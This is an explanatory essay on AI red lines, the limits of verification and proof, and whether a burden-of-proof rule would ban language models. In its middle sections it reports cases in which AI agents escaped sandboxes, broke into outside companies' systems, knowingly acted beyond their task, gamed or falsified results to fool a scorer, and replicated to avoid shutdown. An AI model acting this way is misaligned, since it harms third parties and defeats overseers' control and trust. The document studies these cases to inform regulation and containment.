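People rarely use a model in exactly the form its developer tested. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's job and manner. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under each one. Their forecasts of the highest such probability were off by about 0.05 on average, so developers may be able to anticipate some of this variation. However, the model was answering multiple-choice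 questions, and it might act differently when carrying out a real task.

A model that uses tools has more chances to fail. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the line at each step, a job of 1,000 steps carries a risk of about one in 1,000. Tools also bring in text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, such as a web page, which may have been written by an attacker.

Memory makes each input longer. A tester usually starts an agent with no history, but after a year of work the same agent may have thousands of notes that affect what it does next. A claim that the agent never does something then has to cover every history it could have accumulated.

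Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes a model's parameters. Test results for the old parameters may be a poor guide to the new ones, and a mathematical proof about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one. A developer can control this on its own servers by fixing the version, limiting the model's tools and collecting new evidence before each update, but it cannot do so for an open-weight model that others run.

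### What Rice's theorem rules out

A mathematical proof could avoid the problems of sampling because it would cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Critics sometimes respond that computer science has already shown such a proof to be impossible. They usually mean a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns questions about what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have a certain behavior and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that behavior. Whether a program ever breaks into a computer is a question of this kind.

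The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker could always tell whether a program will break into a computer. Take any program A, and write a program B that simulates A in isolation and breaks into a computer if, and only if, the simulation stops. Checking B would then reveal whether A stops. This would work for every program A, which contradicts Turing's result, so the perfect checker cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of this proof.

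The theorem does not rule out settling the question for a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions. It is easy to prove that a program that only prints the date will never break into a computer. Engineers can also design much more complicated programs so that such a proof is possible.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes the theorem less of an obstacle, because the regulator doesn't need a procedure that works on every program. It only has to check the proof that comes with each application, and it can refuse any application without one. Some safe programs will therefore be refused. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a result of this kind in its title. These mistakes affect harmless products, as mistakes under Russell's rule already do.

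Rice's theorem may not apply to a language model on its own. If the model's prompts and replies have a maximum length, it always stops, and someone with unlimited time could check every case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* notes that exact evaluation is possible for some restricted designs with inputs of fixed length. For such a language model, the difficulty is that 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts are too many to check in practice. An agent that writes and runs its own programs, with memory that can keep growing, is closer to the unrestricted programs the theorem covers.

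### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers have built tools, called verifiers, that prove claims about neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach. The verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates limits on what each layer could produce from them. If the limits on the final output exclude the forbidden result, the verifier has proved that no input in the range can produce it.

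The limits are often looser than they need to be. In one of the paper's examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2*x*₁, so it must lie between −2 and 2. But a simple verifier records only that *y*₁ and *y*₂ each lie between −2 and 2, not that they depend on the same inputs, so it calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. Over many layers, this can make the limits too wide to prove anything.

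Better methods track some of these connections. If the limits are still too wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero, so each unit whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases. Fifty such units can create 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers often do much better than the worst case, so their results in practice matter more than this theoretical limit.

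An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 30 sets. The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the claim or finding a counterexample.

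The networks were small compared with language models. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times larger. Language models are also transformers, which are especially hard to verify. One set of problems used image-recognition transformers that its designers had deliberately kept small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The task was to determine whether changing each color value in a picture by at most 1/255 could change the network's label for it.

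Another set, which comes closer to a red line, includes a network of about 4,000 parameters that recognizes when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model converts each question into 30 numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a question. A proof would not cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that has to answer honestly, and a new rewording might fall outside the box.

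Memory also limits what verifiers can do. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two graphics processors, and one of their methods cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent on certain networks without loosening the bounds it computed. But a verifier for the largest language models would need to handle thousands of times as many parameters.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. A regulator would want a proof that it could check with separate software, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

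Verifiers can handle much larger models by proving less about them. *BEAVER* (2025) tests a verifier on five open-weight language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. The verifier can examine every output sequence whose probability is above a chosen tolerance and ignore the rest.

Showing that each harmful output is improbable may not be enough if many different outputs would count as a violation. Suppose the tolerance is one in a million, and a model could express the same harmful instructions in ten million ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Every version would fall below the tolerance, but the model would have a 10 percent chance of producing one of them. A developer could lower the tolerance, but the verifier would then have to examine many more sequences. Even a complete check of the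 model's possible replies to one prompt would leave all the other prompts to check.

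## Recorded cases of AI systems crossing the proposed lines

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cross a red line, but one recorded violation is enough to disprove that claim. By December 2026, models had crossed the line against breaking into computers in many recorded cases, nearly all during training or testing. The evidence on self-replication and help with weapons came mainly from experiments, in which researchers had usually asked for the behavior they were measuring.

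### Self-replication in experiments

Researchers at Fudan University told agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, to clone themselves. The agents had success rates of 50 and 90 percent respectively, which were more alarming because both models were weaker than the leading models of the time. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds that the agents could use copying to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of replicas, and warns that this might end in "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

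That warning goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Copying files and starting a program are routine computing tasks. The researchers had asked for the copies, so the trials would count as violations by the two models only if the red line banned the capability itself.

A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), explained why other laboratories had not found the same result. Those laboratories had split replication into subtasks, and models had failed some of these for lack of planning, creativity or persistence. The Fudan experiments tested the whole task from start to finish. A complete task in an easy setting may be less demanding than one component in a hard setting, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

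RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, running the model on new machines, and staying on them. AISI later reported that success on component tasks of this kind had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in controlled settings.

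This rise could increase success on the whole task by a much larger factor. Suppose replication takes four stages, and a model's chance of success at each is independent of the others. At 5 percent per stage, it completes all four in about six of every million attempts (0.05⁴). At 60 percent per stage, it completes all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴). A twelvefold rise in the success rate per stage therefore produces a rise of about 20,000-fold for the whole task. Real stages differ in difficulty and an agent can retry a failed one, so this example shows only that low scores on individual stages can be misleading, because success on the whole task can grow much faster once those scores start to rise.

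*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer experiment, which tests whether agents replicate themselves as a means of keeping an AI service running as demand changes. In one version, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to reclaim resources. Assigning this job presumably authorizes some copying, so the experiment can reveal a violation only if the agent is also given a limit on copying. The paper treats ignoring resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate as especially worrying.

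*Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal proposal from November 2026, would require registration of every copy and sub-agent when it is created, and prohibit unregistered replication. It relies on registration rather than approval because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case. Software can check a register, so this rule is easy to test. But if nobody registered the copies made in the Fudan trials, those copies would count as violations, even though the researchers had asked for them.

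In the break-ins of 2026, the agents left tools and stolen data on other people's machines, which is different from leaving a working copy of a model. Anthropic stated that no model had copied itself out of the company's systems in any of its cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

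About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though the test version had fewer safeguards than the versions customers used.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used this way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

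OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they broke in mainly to find out how it worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

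This would be a violation under any plausible definition of a break-in, because Hugging Face had not given permission and the agents' instructions restricted them to one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might help with the task. METR found that agents generally recognized the activity was out of scope but joined because they expected it to be useful and tended to help their peers, so a more precise definition would not have stopped them.

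The behavior had started in training two months earlier. On May 8 an agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break through the service that supplied its software packages. By May 26 other agents had used that service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed. On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the following day.

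Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a high reward, which made such behavior more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

METR had roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified the recorded results of some commands, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer. A red line that is tested against the record of a run works only if that record is accurate, so a regulator would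 need logs that the agent cannot alter.

### Other break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three organizations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

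Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 96 percent chance of showing no break-in. But the risk was concentrated in a few badly configured exercises, so a developer could have run many more tests of other kinds without seeing a break-in.

AISI found violations far more often than Anthropic did, in a much smaller set of runs. From July 25 to 28, it ran agents on two cybersecurity challenges 122 times, and ten of these runs contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference from Anthropic's rate is weak evidence about the models, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

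The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A red line that prohibits only *gaining* access would not cover failed attempts. Criminal law often punishes attempts by people, and a legislator would probably want the same for AI systems, since a model that fails today may succeed after its next update.

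India reported its first cases on October 15. The Straits Times's *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that models under test had read confidential business records, and that none of the firms had noticed. An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* said the models were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In one case, agents working with an American company's data reached the systems of an Indian contractor that had worked for that company. In another, agents found passwords that a firm had stored in plain text. India's cybersecurity agency judged that the models had gone beyond what their tasks authorized, which is close to how a red line would need to be defined.

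OpenAI also apologized after one of its agents hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Google and Meta had also made disclosures. The Meta and Anthropic cases may share a cause. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reports that Irregular, a contractor that builds imitation networks for testing models, had left some of those networks connected to the real internet. Irregular's clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

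On October 30, the American software company WorkOS discovered that someone had been copying customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an independent security researcher came forward and said that their AI agent had escaped from a sandbox during a test. The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for automated security testing that criminals had also used. The records included names, email addresses and details of sales conversations, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). WorkOS and an outside firm used technical evidence to confirm that the researcher's agent had carried out the intrusion. They did not publish how it had left the sandbox, so the claim that it escaped, rather than that someone configured it badly, rests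 largely on the researcher's word.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic considered its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude's task was to attack a target and capture a flag, and test designers deliberately make imitation companies look real. A human security tester given the same false information might well have attacked the same machines.

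This explanation fits the internal research model best. That model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Opus 4.7 also recognized in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic saw signs of improvement in its newest model's conduct, but cautioned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

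The explanation is much weaker for OpenAI, whose agents forced their way out of a sandbox that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks that gave the agents a reason to look for a way out, but agents in real use will also meet tasks they cannot complete. AISI's case falls somewhere between the two. The institute intentionally gave its agents internet access but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told them what they were not allowed to do online.

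None of this affects whether a violation occurred, because the owners of the machines had given no permission, and a tester cannot give it for them by telling a model that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. The cause does matter for prevention. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope, so a legal duty to supply a signed list of permitted machines might have prevented Anthropic's break-ins. At OpenAI, where agents knowingly ignored the limits of their task, software outside the model would have had to enforce the list.

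### Help with weapons

The best experiment on weapons measured what people could do in a laboratory, rather than what information a model would give them. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models or ordinary internet resources. The tasks simulated the laboratory work of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

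These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the rough 95 percent range for AI's effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial therefore can't rule out either that AI is useless to novices or that it nearly doubles their success rate.

The burden of proof determines which of these possibilities the law assumes. A regulator could not use this result to show that the models gave substantial help, and a developer could not use it to show that they did not, because the range includes a substantial effect. The developer would need a larger trial, or easier tasks at which more people succeed. The trial also provides little evidence about the more capable models of 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training.

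Whether the models in the trial crossed a line depends on how the line is worded. Under the Beijing scientists' standard, which concerns a substantial increase in people's ability, there is no evidence that they did. Under the OECD.AI post's standard, a model crosses the line when it gives detailed, actionable help to an unauthorized user, even if the user then ruins the experiment. An assessor would have to read the conversations to apply that standard, because completion rates don't measure what help the models gave.

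Developers had meanwhile begun to act on their own uncertainty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. This resembles Russell's burden of proof because doubt counted against the developer, but Anthropic could still sell the model with the added protections. Under a behavioral red line, it would also have had to show that those protections kept the model from giving such help.

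### Harm before release

A rule that takes effect when a company sells a system would have missed most of the intrusions.

| Case | Stage | Would approval before sale have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May 2026 | Training | No |
| Hugging Face | Developer's test | No, the main model was never for sale |
| Anthropic's three organizations | Developer's test, with a contractor | No |
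| AISI's 122 runs | Government test | Only if approval had covered the models without their usual safeguards |
| Indian firms | Developers' research and tests | No |
| WorkOS | Outside researcher's test | Possibly, if approval had covered the agent's software |

Some of these models might even have won approval as products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments, its product's instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are the companies' own findings. If the reduction OpenAI reported had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, up to seven would still have done so.

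A rule that applies at sale could have had an indirect effect, because a developer that must eventually prove that its product never breaks into computers has a reason to investigate the first escape in training. But that incentive is weak for a research model the developer never plans to sell, and a model of that kind did most of the damage in July.

To cover these cases, the law would have to apply as soon as an agent can run code on a machine with any route to other people's computers. Developers test a model partly to find out what it will do, so the law could not require the same proof before testing as at release. Instead, the developer would have to prove that the test environment can contain the model even if it tries to escape, which is the control argument in a safety case.

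OpenAI's experience indicates what that proof should include. Its agents had no direct internet connection, but they shared a service that did, and flaws in that service let them reach the internet. OpenAI now wants several independent barriers, because it assumes a model may defeat any one of them. It also wants to keep trying to break its own defenses. Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every route to the internet before testing and monitored the runs as they happened. A regulator could require both the checks and the monitoring, and could also ask for evidence that each task is solvable or that the agent has an acceptable way to give up.

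The law would also need to specify when developers must stop testing. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's servers, and staff who later investigated an alert were free to let the test continue. If the law had required OpenAI to stop after the first escape until it had found and fixed the cause, the July attack would have been much less likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

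However, treating every escape as a full violation would cause trouble, because models in training constantly try shortcuts, and many of these involve files or services on the developer's own network that the developer did not mean to make accessible. A legislator could require a report and a halt after such escapes, but reserve the red line for access to somebody else's computers. Investigators would then need more than the developer's summary. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

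The duty would have to bind everyone who runs such tests, since the cases involved a contractor, a government institute and a lone researcher as well as the developers. It would also have to avoid punishing disclosure. The companies disclosed the Indian cases voluntarily, and Anthropic found its own cases only because it looked for them. If a violation brought a heavy penalty and nobody had to review old records, developers would be safest leaving those records unreviewed.

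Even a well-designed rule might halt important tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A regulator who placed the burden of proof on laboratories would have to refuse permission for tests of the most capable models, including tests meant to supply the evidence for release. Developers could still run some tests on machines with no physical connection to outside networks, but not tests like AISI's, which gave agents live internet access to see what they would do with it.

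## Whether the requirement would ban today's language models

Russell's rule, combined with the difficulty of proving anything about a language model, leads to a drastic conclusion:

1. A developer may sell an AI system only after showing that it will not cross the red lines.
2. Nobody can show this for a large language model, because it is a black box.
3. Therefore nobody may sell a large language model.

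Some people accept that the rule would ban today's language models and would enforce it anyway. Others think a ban would do so much harm that the rule must be wrong. The claim that nobody can show compliance is also disputable, because it depends on how much evidence the law demands and what kind of product the developer wants to sell.

### Those who accept the ban

Russell argued in his essay that no large language model can be shown to comply with even four red lines. Mashable's *'AI red lines' campaign launches at U.N. Here's what they might be* (2025) pointed out that, if so, none of the models then on sale could have stayed on the market. The article called the idea that AI companies would shut down their models voluntarily a greater "hallucination" than anything ChatGPT could produce.

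Russell (2023) wanted a law because he thought companies were unlikely to give up on language models voluntarily while investors were putting billions of dollars a month into them. He gave this view in his July testimony, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives two reasons why developers "probably" cannot show that today's language models comply. First, the models are black boxes, so developers cannot trace why one produces a particular output. Second, even if they could, the analysis would probably show that the model will cross the line. Developers train these models to imitate people, and a model that does this well may also pick up unsafe behavior, such as copying itself out of an apparent urge to survive.

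The point about imitation is much more damaging than the one about opacity. Better tools for examining networks might eventually get language models approved if opacity were the only problem, but they would give a regulator grounds to refuse the models if imitation makes them unsafe. The break-ins of 2026 do not settle whether it does, because OpenAI's agents seem to have learned to break in partly from rewards in later training, and a developer could change those rewards without abandoning language models.

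### The case against a ban

A ban would stop many uses that don't come close to crossing a red line. A student practicing Spanish would lose a tutor because the same model might attack a server for somebody else. Banks and hospitals would lose help finding flaws in their own software, while criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded. In a document that Fortune quoted in 2023, Google asked for regulation "proportionately tailored to mitigate risks" that still allowed innovation. Withdrawing every language model seems unlikely to meet that description.

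Russell himself gave one of the largest estimates of AI's potential value. He told the Senate that general-purpose AI could raise global output about tenfold, a gain with a present value of roughly $14 quadrillion. If a ban delayed that gain by one year, the loss at a 5 percent annual discount rate would be about $670 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

However, losing control of AI could forfeit the whole sum. A 5 percent chance of that has about the same expected cost as a one-year delay, so on this crude calculation the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about five percentage points. The calculation counts only money and assumes that banning today's products would delay general-purpose AI, although Russell doubted in 2023 that scaling up language models would be enough to produce it.

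Supporters of open-weight models could add that the rule would leave the market to a few companies. The cost of preparing evidence is largely fixed. If a safety case cost $10 million (an invented figure), a company with 100 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $100. A developer that publishes its model's parameters would find it even harder to meet the requirement, because it can't control what other people do with them. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patients' records private would have to send those records to one of the remaining companies or stop using a model.

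Foreign competition is another objection. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell described the head of a leading AI company who feared the technology but felt unable to slow down because rivals would overtake the company. A country that imposed the requirement alone might face the same problem. An international agreement could solve it, but the Trump administration rejected calls for a legally binding global oversight body in September 2025, according to Fast Company (2025).

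A ban on sales would give foreign companies no advantage within the country that adopted it, since they would have to meet the same requirement, as foreign carmakers and drug companies do. They would gain in other markets, though. Domestic laboratories could still develop models, but they would lose much of the revenue that pays for development.

These drawbacks are serious and give a government good reason to avoid a stricter standard than it needs, but they are not evidence that the models are safe. When a medicine fails its trials, its maker may also lose business to competitors abroad, and regulators do not approve the medicine for that reason.

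### Four products and three kinds of evidence

The law could require a mathematical proof, a numerical bound on the risk, or a safety case. The table gives a rough judgment of how four kinds of product would have fared under each standard in late 2026.

| Product | Mathematical proof | Numerical bound | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable chat model with tools, open to the public | No | Unlikely | Doubtful |
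| The same model behind filters, for approved users only | Only for the software around it | Possible, if the limit is moderate | Possible |
| Capable open-weight model | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Narrow system that can only choose from a fixed list of answers | Yes, for most red lines | Yes | Yes |

The chat model would have the most trouble meeting the requirement of any product that runs on a company's own servers, because anyone can attack it and its tools let it act on other computers. At a billion queries a day, showing that it meets a strict numerical bound would take more than a trillion tests without a violation, and even those would not cover inputs that attackers choose. A safety case would have to show that the model can be trusted or that its barriers would hold. After the break-ins of 2026, a cautious regulator would have good reason to doubt both.

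Restricting access reduces the number of tests needed. If 10,000 approved users each send 100 requests a day, showing fewer than one violation a year would take about 1.1 billion clean tests, a thousand times fewer. That is still a lot, but the developer can offer other evidence too. It can measure how often requests get past all the filters together, cut off a user who keeps trying to break the rules, and prove that ordinary software limits the model to a fixed list of machines. The people who would lose access are mostly those the developer can't identify.

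The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters or on limiting access to approved users, so it would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after retraining. A small model might pass, but the most capable ones probably would not.

A program that reads chest X-rays and returns one of 14 diagnoses is an example of the narrow system. Its network may be as hard to understand as a language model, but the developer doesn't need to understand it to prove that the program can't give advice on weapons, because none of the 14 diagnoses contains any. The program could still miss a tumor, but no red line forbids diagnostic errors.

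The argument that the requirement would ban all of today's language models holds only if the law demands mathematical proof about the model itself. Under a safety-case standard, the rule would keep the most capable models away from the general public and stop their developers from publishing the parameters, but some companies could still sell access. The regulator would also have to use much more judgment, and might approve unsafe models or reject safe ones.

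### Designing a system so that proof is possible

Developers could also stop trying to prove things about existing models and build systems that are easier to prove things about. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs. Russell and Bengio are among the paper's 17 authors. Each design has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
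- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof or a reliable numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system proposes a sequence for a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification forbids sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The machine makes the sequence only if the verifier can establish that the risk is below a set limit.

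A language model that nobody understands can propose the sequence, because the guarantee covers only sequences that pass the verifier. Russell's rule would then allow a company to sell the model as part of a larger system, though not on its own.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that people can require even "inscrutable" AI systems to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend, and that building AI to meet provable requirements is the only way to be sure of controlling it. The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the result without understanding the AI system or the proof.

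In his 2023 testimony, Russell mentioned an existing version of this idea called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe and the computer checks the proof before running the program. He acknowledged that few people had adopted this method.

The paper grades verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and an automated tool that adapts its attacks to the system's responses reaches level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior it has not yet covered. Most evidence about language models is well below level 8.

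A guarantee also weakens over time if the world model is imperfect. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. A system with a proof of safety for *n* steps will then stay safe with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million, this is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. They also suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong.

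### Progress on writing proofs

Formal proofs have usually taken a lot of expert work. It took roughly 20 person-years to prove that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, met its specification. AI could greatly reduce this work. A system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that software could check. Omohundro expected such abilities to make verified software widely available.

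But proofs that take less work are useful only if someone has correctly stated what to prove. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes formal guarantees for the boundary through which an AI agent acts, regardless of the model behind it. In one experiment, the verifier accepted a specification even though nothing was monitoring safety when the program ran. The proof also covers only a mathematical description of the software, so it excludes hardware faults and timing problems. The paper recommends using a sandbox as well.

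A provable system may also be less capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses turning what a network has learned into verified code, and gives an example of its limits. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the method her brain uses to recognize her mother. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, under strict definitions of these terms, that a system cannot always match human ability if it never makes a false claim and people assume that it never does.

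In the recorded talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that companies offering only verified tools could not compete with those selling generally capable AI. A law that bound every seller would remove this disadvantage in the country that passed it, but not in countries without such a law.

### Proofs and the physical world

NASA engineers used formal verification on part of the landing system of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The proof covered the design of the onboard computing but not the parachute, the Martian weather or a faulty transistor, any of which could have destroyed the rover.

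Critics see the same gap in plans for guaranteed safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by the paper's co-author Ammann, names Andrew Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics of the approach. A common objection is that nobody can build a world model good enough to support a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that modeling the relevant biology would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

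Omohundro replied that he had never proposed predicting which DNA is dangerous, although the 2024 paper, which he co-wrote, describes an AI agent that would judge the risk of any given sequence. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The list makes the proof far more realistic, but the proof would no longer show that the permitted sequences are harmless. A vaccine researcher with a new sequence would also have to wait for the board to approve it.

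Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact and still support a sound guarantee. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, and the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact temperature. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

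This works when the system can still act under a cautious assumption. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could make such an assumption about human psychology. Under a cautious assumption, almost any message might manipulate somebody, so the verifier would block nearly everything. Proofs therefore suit the red lines on intrusion and self-replication much better than those on weapons advice and defamation. A program can check which machines an agent contacts, but whether a sentence is false and harmful depends on facts about the world and the people who read it.

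Hatfield-Dodds considered even the more modest claims unrealistic. The organizers of the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper had offered him co-authorship, but he did not believe the paper's core claims. He called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and a British government agency was funding projects to test the idea.

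*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a different problem. A system can pass the verifier and still cause a catastrophe if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them, as nuclear regulators do. This is a good reason to prefer such a system to one with hidden assumptions, but the explicit assumptions could still be false.

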